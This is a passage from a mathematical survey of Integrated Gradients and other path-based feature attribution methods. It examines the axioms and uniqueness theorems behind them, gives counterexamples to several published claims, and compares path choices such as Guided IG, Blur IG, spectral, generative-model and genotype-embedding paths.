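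The running example illustrates the proof. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, feature 1 has the trace $2t^2$ in $F = x_1^2x_2$. It has the same trace in the model $G = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1^3$, where feature 2 has a trace of zero. Feature 2 must therefore get zero attribution in $G$, and by completeness feature 1 gets the whole change in output, $2/3$. Since feature 1 has the same trace in both models, it must also get $2/3$ in $F$. The same argument with $\tfrac{1}{3}x_2^3$ shows that feature 2 gets $1/3$ in $F$.

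The argument never uses linearity, continuity or independence of speed. It relies almost entirely on separability and the assumption that only the trace matters. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that a rule that gave different answers for identical traces would be using information from outside the path's coordinate contributions. That defense is reasonable if one has already decided to explain the output by a single path. But the assumption rules out the Shapley value from the start, since averaging over orders requires evaluating the model at many points away from any one path, so the theorem cannot replace Friedman's.

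Separability can fail when a path crosses itself, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The loop around the unit square is an example, even if its corners are rounded to make it smooth. On $x_1x_2$, one circuit contributes $-1$ to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2. If a model had the same trace for feature 1 and none for feature 2, its output would fall by 1 around the circuit, which is impossible because the circuit ends where it starts. Uniqueness also fails here, because a rule that counts the circuit twice satisfies all the other assumptions. It gives $(-2, 3)$ for the path in the table, where the integral gives $(-1, 2)$. IG does not have this problem, because straight lines between distinct points never cross themselves.

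## What singles out the straight-line path

Every average of monotone path methods satisfies the axioms of the repaired theorem, so choosing IG requires a further argument. Sundararajan and colleagues offered one in 2017, claiming that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry between interchangeable features. The claim is false as stated, but later theorems single out IG using other axioms.

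### Why symmetry is not enough

In the 2017 proof, a path that isn't straight has a stretch where feature $i$ is ahead of feature $j$. The counterexample is a model that changes only on this stretch, where it equals $(x_i - a)(x_j - a)$ for a constant $a$. Each feature's partial derivative is the other's distance from $a$, so feature $j$ gets more credit. The two features are interchangeable in this model, so the path violates the symmetry axiom.

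However, the proof compares attributions only for the baseline $(0, \ldots, 0)$ and the input $(1, \ldots, 1)$, where all features share both values. Nothing follows for inputs whose features differ. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, turned this gap into a counterexample. To each coordinate of the straight line between two points in the plane, they add the term

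$$t(t-1)\big[(x_1' - x_2')^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2\big],$$

with its sign reversed for a feature that falls. If the two features share both their baseline value and their input value, the bracket is zero and the path is straight. Otherwise it generally bends. The axiom cannot exclude this path, because it applies only when the features share both values, and in that case the path is the same as IG's.

Lerma and Lucas say that their path is monotone, but this holds only if the bracket is no larger than the distance each feature travels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a version that is always monotone:

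$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,2)$, this path is $(t, 2t^4)$. Feature 1 gets $\int_0^1 2t^4\,dt = 0.4$ and feature 2 gets the remaining 1.6, whereas IG gives 1 to each. At the input $(1,1)$ the two methods agree.

Lerma and Lucas also prove that if two features have equal values at both ends of a smooth, strictly monotone path, the path satisfies the symmetry axiom for them if and only if they stay equal throughout. With a black baseline, equally bright pixels must therefore stay equally bright along the path, but pixels of different brightness can brighten on different schedules. This leaves room for methods whose curved paths depend on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) both argue that their paths preserve symmetry, although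 the latter repeats the 2017 uniqueness theorem.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger axiom. If $F$ is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline should swap their attributions, even if the values differ. Paths other than the straight line also satisfy this axiom. For example, one can use the straight line everywhere except from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, where feature 1 moves first, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$, where feature 2 moves first. These two paths are mirror images, so the axiom holds.

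Lerma and Lucas do not take their result as an argument against IG. They call their own path artificial and would not give up straight lines without some justification. That is sensible, but it makes simplicity the reason for choosing IG, and the axiom adds little to that choice.

### Changes of units

The missing condition is *affine scale invariance*: changing a feature's units, in the model, the input and the baseline together, leaves attributions unchanged. If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, we can convert the data to Celsius and put a converter in front of the model. The predictions are the same, so the attributions should be too. Formally, for any map $T$ that replaces $x_i$ by $cx_i + d$ with $c \neq 0$,

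$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies this axiom and preserves symmetry. If we choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1, these features have the same baseline value and the same input value. Symmetry then forces them to stay equal along the path, so the path is the diagonal of the unit cube. Converting back to the original units turns this diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

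The bent path above fails this test. If we measure feature 2 in units twice as large, $x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$ becomes $2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The path is now straight, and the attributions change from $(0.4, 1.6)$ to $(1,1)$.

Both axioms are necessary, since the path that moves feature 1 first passes the unit test but breaks symmetry. Monotonicity is necessary as well. Consider the path

$$(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1),$$

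which returns along the diagonal in the middle, and stretch it to fit other boxes. Its attributions are those of moving feature 1 first, plus those of moving feature 2 first, minus IG's. It satisfies both axioms, yet on the running example $x_1^2x_2$ it gives $(0,1) + (1,0) - (2/3,1/3) = (1/3, 2/3)$, which reverses IG's shares.

Affine scale invariance is convincing for model features, perhaps more so than any other axiom in this section, because an explanation should not depend on whether temperature is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But it covers only changes of scale and zero point, so replacing an income with its logarithm can still change IG's attributions. No single monotone path can both preserve symmetry and be invariant under every increasing recoding of a feature. A recoding of feature 1 that keeps its end values can move any intermediate value to any other, so an invariant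 path could change feature 1 only while feature 2 is at one of its own end values. With two features, this leaves only the paths along the edges of the box, which violate symmetry.

### Proportional shares

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) looked for axioms that single out IG among all attribution methods. They used *proportionality*, an axiom from the cost-sharing literature. It requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 216 at $(5,1)$. IG attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the feature values, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

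They claimed that IG is the only method satisfying linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality. They treated completeness as part of the problem's definition. In their proof, they changed units to move the baseline to zero, wrote the model as a non-decreasing function minus a linear one, and applied a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin to both parts.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap as in the 2017 claim about path methods. The two parts are valid cost-sharing problems, but their attributions can still be negative under linearity and affine scale invariance, as the looped path shows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the result by also assuming non-decreasing positivity. They prove that IG is the only method satisfying completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Their theorem also covers ReLU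 networks wherever IG is defined, and it no longer assumes symmetry or dummy.

A direct calculation on the running example shows why proportionality is so restrictive. We can write $x_1^2x_2$ as a combination of cubes:

$$6x_1^2x_2 = (2x_1 + x_2)^3 - 2(x_1 + x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3 .$$

The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$. If we measure feature 1 in half-sized units, its value becomes 2, and the first cube depends only on the sum of the two features, $2 + 1$. Proportionality then splits the cube's value of 27 between features 1 and 2 in the ratio 2 to 1. Each of the other terms contains only one feature, and that feature receives the term's full value.

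| Term | Value at (1,1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2x_1+x_2)^3$ | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| $-2(x_1+x_2)^3$ | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| $-6x_1^3$ | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Dividing by 6 gives $(2/3, 1/3)$, the same attribution as IG, although the calculation does not use a path. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums, so the same method works for all polynomials. Non-decreasing positivity is needed only to extend the result from polynomials to other models.

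Proportionality is clearly a reasonable demand when investors put money into a common fund whose return depends on the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible there than for model features. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls it desirable in computer vision, where the features are pixel intensities and share a unit. It is harder to justify for features with different units, such as age and blood pressure, because their sum has no meaning.

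Combined with affine scale invariance, however, the axiom applies to any model that passes a weighted score through another function, such as logistic regression. It requires each feature's credit to be proportional to the points that feature added to the score, and those points do share a unit. This is a better argument for proportionality in machine learning than the one about investors.

Proportionality isn't a decisive reason to choose the straight-line path, though. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 5.5, with a steep but smooth threshold, and an applicant gets 5 points for income and 1 for employment. IG gives income five sixths of the credit for the approval. But neither feature would have been enough alone, which is a reason to divide the credit equally, as the Shapley value does. Proportional credit reflects each feature's contribution to the score, and someone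 who wants to know what the decision depended on may prefer another rule.

Sundararajan and Najmi also use their reduction to cost sharing to show that if *demand monotonicity* replaces proportionality, the Shapley value is the only remaining method. Under this axiom, if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's input value must not lower its attribution. IG violates it. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, IG attributes the entire change of 1 to feature 1. If we raise feature 1 to 4, feature 2 becomes the smaller and gets all the credit, so feature 1's attribution falls from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from $1/2$ to $3/2$.

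### Comparing one feature with another

The next characterization uses *symmetric monotonicity* and no conditions on units or sums. A feature's attribution per unit is its attribution divided by its change from baseline to input. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if $\partial F/\partial x_i \le \partial G/\partial x_j$ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, feature $i$'s attribution per unit in $F$ is no greater than feature $j$'s in $G$. A feature that doesn't change gets zero attribution.

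Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt a 1985 proof by Young about cost allocation to show that only IG satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. In the running example, the partial derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ with respect to feature 2 is $x_1^2$, which is also the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1^3$ with respect to feature 1. Because the derivatives are equal, the axiom applies in both directions, so the attributions per unit must be equal. In $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1^3$ at $(1,1)$, feature 1 gets the whole output, $1/3$. Feature 2 must therefore get $1/3$ in $x_1^2x_2$, and completeness leaves $2/3$ for feature 1.

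The general proof repeats such exchanges until they determine the attributions for every product of powers. For other analytic models (those that equal a convergent power series near every point), it approximates a partial derivative by polynomials from above and below, and the axiom squeezes the attribution between the two. Extending the proof to ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or replacing the axiom with a version that compares slopes over short intervals instead of derivatives.

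The part of this axiom that compares a feature only with itself is easy to accept. If one credit model responds to income at least as strongly as another everywhere, income should get at least as much attribution per dollar in the first model. But this part doesn't single out IG. Every average of monotone path methods, including the Shapley value, satisfies it, because a larger derivative gives a larger integral along each path.

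Symmetric monotonicity rules out the Shapley value by comparing different features. In $x_1^2x_2$, the response to feature 2 depends on the value of another feature, whereas in $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1^3$ the response to feature 1 depends on its own value. Symmetric monotonicity treats the two cases alike, but the Shapley value attributes $1/2$ to feature 2 in the first model and $1/3$ to feature 1 in the second. Equal treatment is natural when a firm charges several products for the same marginal costs. For model features, it assumes that interactions need no special handling, which is one of the points on which IG and the Shapley value differ.

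### Splitting a product of powers

One can also start from simple models and say directly how to divide their outputs. A *monomial* here is a product of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the rule that each feature's share is proportional to its exponent:

$$A_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1 + \cdots + m_n}\,(x_1 - x_1')^{m_1} \cdots (x_n - x_n')^{m_n}.$$

IG follows this rule because all the distances grow in proportion to $t$ on the straight line. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, feature 1 gets $\int_0^1 100\,t^{100}\,dt = 100/101$ and feature 2 gets $\int_0^1 t^{100}\,dt = 1/101$. This is a ratio of 100 to 1, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally. On the running example the exponents are 2 and 1, so the rule gives $(2/3, 1/3)$, which matches the integral.

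Extending the rule to other models requires linearity and a continuity axiom, which requires the attributions of a model's Taylor polynomials around the baseline to converge to those of the model. For example, $e^{x_1^2x_2}$ has the Taylor series $1 + x_1^2x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^4x_2^2 + \cdots$. Every term except the constant splits 2 to 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the total change of $e - 1$ at $(1,1)$ does too, with about 1.146 going to $x_1$ and 0.573 to $x_2$.

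Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this result for all analytic models, which is slightly too broad. The Taylor series of the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ around 0 diverges when $x$ is greater than $\pi$. At $x = 4$ the polynomials' values do not converge, and by completeness neither do their attributions, so even IG violates the continuity axiom there. The theorem should be restricted to models whose Taylor series converges on a region containing the whole box.

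The two authors prove a separate continuity result for ReLU networks, which have no Taylor series at their kinks. If each ReLU is replaced by the smooth function $\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, IG's attributions for the smoothed network converge to those for the original as $\alpha$ grows, provided that almost all of the path lies outside an exceptional set of zero volume around the kinks.

IG's 100 to 1 split suits questions about small relative changes, since a 1% rise in $x_1$ multiplies the output by about 2.7, while a 1% rise in $x_2$ increases it by only 1%. An equal split suits questions about removing a feature, since setting either one to zero removes the entire output. The theorem doesn't show which split is fair, because its monomial rule already assumes IG's. With the same linearity and continuity axioms, a rule that splits each monomial equally among its features would single out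 the Shapley value instead. The theorem is therefore useful as a compact description of IG, but it gives little independent reason to choose IG.

### Rotating the coordinates

We can also apply attribution inside a network, treating the activations of a hidden layer as the features. Bushnaq and co-authors argued for IG in this setting in *Interpretability*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They wanted to measure how strongly the features in one layer affect those in the next. They argue that hidden layers have no obviously preferred coordinates, so attributions should behave sensibly when we choose new ones.

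Their axiom concerns orthonormal coordinates obtained by rotating the original axes. If the activation vector, measured from the baseline, lies along the first axis, the first coordinate must receive all the attribution and the others none. They claim that only IG satisfies this axiom together with implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy.

In the running example, suppose one new axis points from $(0,0)$ towards $(1,1)$ and a second is at right angles to it. The straight line stays on the first axis, so that axis gets the full attribution of 1. The path that moves feature 1 first leaves the first axis and then returns to it. Integrating along this path in the new coordinates gives $7/6$ to the first axis and $-1/6$ to the second, even though the baseline and the input have the same value on the second axis.

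The first of the proof sketch's two steps cites Friedman for the claim that only averages of monotone path methods satisfy the other four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this claim for networks, so the step needs non-decreasing positivity, which the post does not include.

The next step uses a model with the output $u\,e^{-zd^2}$, where $u$ is the distance travelled towards the input, $d$ is the distance from the straight line and $z$ is a positive constant. The output change is $r$, the distance from baseline to input. By completeness, the directions at right angles to the line together receive

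$$r - \int_0^r e^{-zd^2}\,du = \int_0^r \big(1 - e^{-zd^2}\big)\,du .$$

This quantity is positive for every monotone path that leaves the line, so averaging over such paths cannot cancel it. Therefore, only the straight line assigns zero attribution to those directions.

But this step assumes that we keep the same paths when we rotate the coordinates, which the axiom as worded does not require. In the new coordinates, the baseline and input differ only in the first coordinate, so every monotone path between them runs along the first axis. If a method can choose new paths after the rotation, the Shapley value therefore passes the test, as does every other average of monotone path methods. The argument works if we add non-decreasing positivity and require the same paths in all coordinate systems. That requirement is plausible for a hidden layer whose axes are arbitrary, but less so when the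 next operation is a ReLU on each neuron, which makes the neurons' axes special. It makes no sense for inputs such as age and income.

One commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. They were "pretty skeptical" of IG, saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, and doubted that anyone needs completeness. In their view, no sensible method achieves completeness, and attribution in general has the same problem. Someone replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalized. The objection applies to all the results in this section, since each either assumes completeness or builds it into its rule.

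Another commenter pointed out that replacing an activation with its baseline value and rerunning the model takes less compute than IG. This is true for a single connection. But according to the replies, covering all connections between two layers with $d$ features each takes about $d^2$ forward passes with replacement and a multiple of $d$ backward passes with IG.

An awkward consequence of the axiom also came up in the same discussion. For a single input, the direction that matters is always that of the activation vector itself. Taken literally, this would make every activation vector its own feature, which someone replying for the team behind the post called "clearly nonsense". Apollo Research therefore combined attributions over a dataset by taking their root mean square, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

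### What "unique" amounts to

The four theorems of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn arrive at the same method from different starting points.

| Deciding axioms | IG is unique among | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Monotone path methods | It averages several paths |
| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | Methods with completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity | Proportionality |
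| Symmetric monotonicity | Methods with completeness, linearity and dummy | Comparison between features |
| Monomial rule and Taylor continuity | Linear methods | The monomial rule |

The result in the first row is the closest to the original 2017 claim, and its axioms are the easiest to accept. But it compares IG only with other single-path methods. The Shapley value satisfies both axioms and is excluded only because it averages over paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer a single path because it requires the least computation, which matters in practice but does not affect how much credit a feature deserves. The other theorems cover far more methods, but they rely on axioms that a defender of the Shapley value has specific reasons to reject.

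Adding more axioms will not resolve this, because some attractive axioms conflict. Only IG satisfies the axioms of the proportionality theorem, and the example with $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows that IG violates demand monotonicity, so no method can satisfy both those axioms and demand monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a similar impossibility result from cost sharing and think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They suggest using the axioms that distinguish IG from other methods as a guide to where IG is preferable. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

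The claim that IG is unique is incomplete without the class of methods and the deciding axiom. The case for IG is strongest for explaining how the features' changes added up as they moved together from baseline to input, and weaker for explaining what would have happened without one of them. All four theorems also take the baseline as given, so the attribution they single out is unique only for a particular baseline and input.

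## How attributions change with the path

In the running example $F = x_1^2x_2$, the three simplest paths gave feature 1 shares of 2/3, 0 and 1. Differences like these come entirely from interactions between features in the model, and we can calculate them.

### When the path matters

Suppose first that $F$ is a constant plus a sum of one-feature functions, $F = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. The partial derivative for feature $i$ then depends only on $x_i$, so its attribution is

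$$\int_0^1 f_i'(\gamma_i(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

Only the feature's own end values appear here, so every path gives the same attributions, as Zhang and colleagues also prove.

For the converse, suppose feature 1 runs from $a$ to $c$ and feature 2 from $b$ to $d$ in a rectangle inside the box between baseline and input. Two monotone paths can coincide everywhere except at this rectangle, where one changes feature 1 first and the other changes feature 2 first. The rectangle contributes $F(c,b) - F(a,b)$ to feature 1's attribution on the first path and $F(c,d) - F(a,d)$ on the second. If these are equal for every rectangle, then $F(c,d) = F(a,d) + F(c,b) - F(a,b)$ throughout the box, so $F$ is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. With more features, the same argument applies to each pair. The attributions therefore depend on the path exactly when the model has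 an interaction somewhere in the box.

Green's theorem adds up the rectangles. For a smooth model with two features, let $R$ be the region between a lower path, on which feature 1 is ahead, and an upper path. Then

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 ,$$

and by completeness feature 2 loses what feature 1 gains. In the running example the mixed partial derivative is $2x_1$. The region between the straight line and the path that moves feature 1 first is the triangle below the diagonal, and

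$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^{x_1} 2x_1\,dx_2\,dx_1 = \int_0^1 2x_1^2\,dx_1 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Switching to the straight line therefore moves 2/3 of a unit from feature 2 to feature 1, which changes $(0,1)$ into $(2/3,1/3)$. The triangle above the diagonal contains the other 1/3. Switching from the straight line to the path where feature 2 moves first also moves this 1/3 to feature 1, which changes $(2/3,1/3)$ into $(1,0)$.

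If two paths cross, the regions on either side of the crossing contribute with opposite signs. The region inside a loop contributes once per circuit, so looped paths can change attributions by arbitrarily large amounts. With more than two features, the difference in feature $i$'s attribution between two paths is a sum of area integrals, one for each feature that interacts with $i$.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so the interaction between features comes entirely from the kinks. Comparing the function's values at the corners still measures this interaction. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the comparison gives $F(1,3) - F(0,3) - F(1,0) + F(0,0) = 1$. Feature 1's attribution is therefore lower by 1 when it moves first than when it moves last.

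An experiment in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* agrees with the theory. The study planted 30 causal genetic variants in synthetic data and checked whether attributions ranked them highly. When the effects were additive, a straight path and a path through observed genotypes did about equally well, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.61 and 0.62 at 2,000 training subjects. When the effects included interactions between variants, the straight path scored 0.31 and the path through observed genotypes scored 0.57.

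### The complaint against straight lines

A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, and one between two medical records passes through combinations of values that perhaps no patient has. Critics object that training does not constrain the model at such points, so IG may average gradients that have little to do with how the model responds to real inputs.

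The running example shows how serious this could be. Suppose all the training data lie on the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, which runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrating along the curve gives each feature 1/2. Now add the term $c\,(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$ to the model. On the curve both the term and its gradient are zero, so no prediction on the data changes, whatever the value of $c$. But IG's attributions become

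$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{c}{3},\; \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{c}{3}\right),$$

which is $(0,1)$ for $c = 2$. The path along the data still gives $(1/2,1/2)$.

Following the data removes only part of the problem. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, which moves the input off the curve. The models $x_2^2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same outputs at every point of the curve, so they cannot be distinguished using the training data. But a path through the data gives them different attributions, with $x_2^2$ getting $(0,1)$ as it does on every path.

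*Guided Integrated Gradients* evaluated an image classifier along the straight line from a black baseline to a photograph. The output hardly changed after about 30% of the way, but the gradient remained large, so large positive and negative contributions were cancelling in the total. They need not cancel within each pixel, because gradients at different points of the path were correlated. Pixels far from the object could therefore still receive sizeable attributions.

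The genotype study also measured distance from the data. It used a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. The negative log-likelihood of the genotypes, integrated along the path, was 41.7 for the straight line and 12.3 for a path through observed genotypes. The average gradient was 2.5 times as large on the straight line and varied almost ten times as much from step to step. The two paths agreed on only 38% of the top 100 variants. This is fairly direct evidence for the complaint, but it comes from a single network trained on 217 people, so the gaps between data points are probably wide.

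### Paths that follow the model

Completeness and dummy hold on any path. Whether the other axioms hold depends on how the path is chosen, and the riskiest choice is to let it depend on $F$.

Guided IG does this. At each step it looks at the features that have not yet reached their input values, finds those with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, and moves only these. The software moves 10% of the features at a time. The aim is to keep down the quantity

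$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt,$$

which the paper calls noise. Finding the best path would require knowing $F$ everywhere, so the algorithm is greedy. An anchored version returns to the straight line at evenly spaced points, which stops the path from straying too far. Each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the software cannot compute the gradients for a single image in parallel, as it can for IG.

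Guided IG does not satisfy linearity; the paper left open whether it does. If we add $3x_1$ to the running example, the partial derivatives at $(0,0)$ are $(3,0)$, so feature 2 moves first and the attributions are $(4,0)$. If we add $3x_2$ instead, the derivatives are $(0,3)$, so feature 1 moves first and the attributions are $(0,4)$. The added terms alone receive $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ on any path, so linearity would require $x_1^2x_2$ to receive both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

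This matters when we combine attributions. With IG, we can see why a classifier preferred "cat" to "dog" by subtracting the attributions for the "dog" score from those for the "cat" score. With Guided IG, the result is generally not the attribution of the difference between the scores. In both calculations, Guided IG also gave the interaction to the feature that already had the larger derivative. Some of the tidiness of its maps may come from this tendency rather than from avoiding bad regions.

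Affine scale invariance also fails, because changing a feature's units rescales its derivative and can reverse the order in which features move. This is mostly a problem for tabular data, since pixels share a unit. Implementation invariance still holds because the path depends only on the function, and non-decreasing positivity still holds because no feature reverses direction.

Reported results for Guided IG are mixed. For an Inception network on ImageNet, it matched human outlines of the object better than IG did, with an AUC of 0.712 against 0.655. On retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, well below IG's 0.833, but with 20 anchors it scored 0.863. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) later reported less favourable results. On all six networks in its main ImageNet tests, Guided IG's attributions overlapped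 less with the object than IG's did, and removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the model's confidence less. Under small changes to the input, Guided IG's attributions changed less than IG's in absolute terms on all six networks, but more relative to their size on four of them.

The Guided IG paper also reports a test on closed paths, which applies each method to the three sides of a triangle of images, $A \to B \to C \to A$. It counts any non-zero total for a pixel as error, on the grounds that the path ends at the image where it started. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and a third of IG's. But Green's theorem shows that IG's total around a triangle equals the model's interaction inside it. For the noiseless function $x_1x_2$ on the triangle $(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,0)$, the total is $(-1/2, 1/2)$. A method that always split the output difference equally among all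 pixels would have zero error on this test.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* also makes the path depend on the model, by deriving a metric from the model and taking the shortest path, or geodesic, under that metric. According to its main theorem, the absolute values of the attributions sum to $|F(x) - F(x')|$ if and only if the path is this geodesic. Positive and negative attributions therefore never cancel along the geodesic.

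The theorem cannot be right as stated. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives attributions $(1,-1)$, so their absolute values sum to 2 while the output difference is 0, whatever the metric. The "only if" part is also a problem, because both the diagonal and the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ meet the condition on $x_1^2x_2$. It is also unclear whether the property is desirable, since feature 2 does lower the output of $x_1 - x_2$ and an explanation ought to report that. Guided IG's noise measure has the same weakness, since it equals 2 for $x_1 - x_2$ on every monotone path.

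### Paths that follow the image

Other methods use a path that does not depend on $F$, which preserves linearity and implementation invariance. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) explains that IG's path scales the image's intensity, while Blur IG's path applies a Gaussian filter of varying strength.

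The argument for the Gaussian filter relies on a theorem from scale-space theory, which shows that it is the only filter that is symmetric, changes continuously with scale, combines two blurs into one stronger blur, and never creates new structure as the blur increases. These properties concern images, so they justify the sequence of blurred images but don't show that it yields better attributions. In the Guided IG paper's tests against human annotations, Blur IG beat IG on three of five combinations of network and dataset. In Myana and colleagues' deletion tests, it beat IG on three of six networks.

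In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) use a path that introduces the largest components of the difference between image and baseline first. They treat the difference in each colour channel as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple layers. The largest layers usually hold the broad shapes, while the smallest hold texture and noise. An overlap parameter controls how much the layers' introductions overlap; a value of 1 gives IG, and the experiments use 0.4. The decomposition takes little compute, and the method needs no generative model. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than other path methods, though the scores also vary with the baseline. At every stage, the part of the difference added so far is the best approximation of its rank to the full difference (exactly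 so when layers enter one at a time), but they state that this optimality does not make the attributions faithful.

They also write that their method keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, which is too strong. Take a black baseline and an image of four pixels,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the layers enter one after the other. The first layer takes the top-left pixel to 1.17 and the top-right pixel to 0.72, and the second brings both to 1. For a model that multiplies these two pixels, the attributions are about 0.28 and 0.72. The pixels are interchangeable in the model and have equal values at both ends, so the symmetry axiom requires 1/2 each. What Kim and colleagues prove is a different symmetry: if rotating or reflecting the image by a rearrangement of pixels never changes the output, the attribution map rotates or reflects with it.

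The black pixel in this example rises to 0.45 and then returns to 0. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can thus receive a non-zero attribution, and non-decreasing positivity can fail. Blurring has similar effects, because a dark pixel beside a bright spot brightens under a moderate blur and darkens again under a stronger one.

### Paths from generative models

A generative model can address the complaint about unrealistic inputs more directly. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a few latent numbers and decodes them again. The method finds the shortest route between the latent codes of the baseline and the input, using the decoder to measure distance in image space. It then decodes the route into a series of images and integrates the classifier's gradient along them. Because the autoencoder is separate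 from the classifier, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold as long as the autoencoder stays fixed. However, the decoded path runs between reconstructions of the baseline and the input. Unless the reconstructions are exact, the attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the reconstructions, not for the original images. A poor decoder can also produce unrealistic images along the path.

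Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a flow model, which learns a velocity field that carries samples of random noise to realistic images. To explain a classifier's output for an image, they run the flow backwards from the image to noise, then forwards again. At each forward step, they multiply the classifier's gradient at each pixel by the change in that pixel, and add the result to the pixel's attribution. Among all flows from noise to data, they aim for the one with the least average squared speed. This criterion comes from optimal transport and does not involve the classifier.

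In theory, the ideal flow moves every image in a straight line, so the method reduces to IG with a reference point matched to each input, and any bend in a learned path is an approximation error. Zhang and colleagues compared their learned path with a straight line between the same endpoints. The straight line did slightly better when they deleted important pixels, and the learned path did slightly better when they inserted them. The learned paths were nearly straight, 1% to 2% longer than the direct distance. Any advantage the method has over ordinary IG therefore seems to come from its reference points.

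The explanation can depend heavily on the random seed used to train the generative model, even though that model takes no part in the prediction. When Zhang and colleagues trained the basic flow with three different seeds and kept the classifier the same, the feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.66. A second round of training that straightens the flow raised this to 0.88.

### Paths through a learned embedding

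Genotypes and words are discrete. For example, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, and a network first converts this number into a learned vector called an embedding. The network can't evaluate values between genotypes, so path methods have to work in the embedding space.

Implementation invariance can fail when IG is applied through an embedding of discrete inputs. Suppose two networks each output 1 if a person carries both of two variants and 0 otherwise. Both embed absence as 0 and presence as 1, but one then computes $e_1e_2$ and the other $e_1^2e_2$. They agree on every possible person, yet IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$ for the first and $(2/3,1/3)$ for the second. The attributions differ because the path passes through points between 0 and 1, where the networks disagree and which correspond to no genotype.

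To reduce this dependence on invented points, the genotype study links each genotype in the training data to its five nearest neighbours, finds the shortest route from a healthy control to the patient, and joins the genotypes along it with straight lines in the embedding space. If each step changed only one variant, that variant would receive the difference between the model's outputs at the two genotypes, and the attributions would not depend on the embedding. The actual steps are much larger. The average subject's nearest neighbour differed at 198 variants, and the average route had about four steps. Most of the attribution is therefore still divided among variants at points between observed genotypes, and the study reports that implementation invariance is lost.

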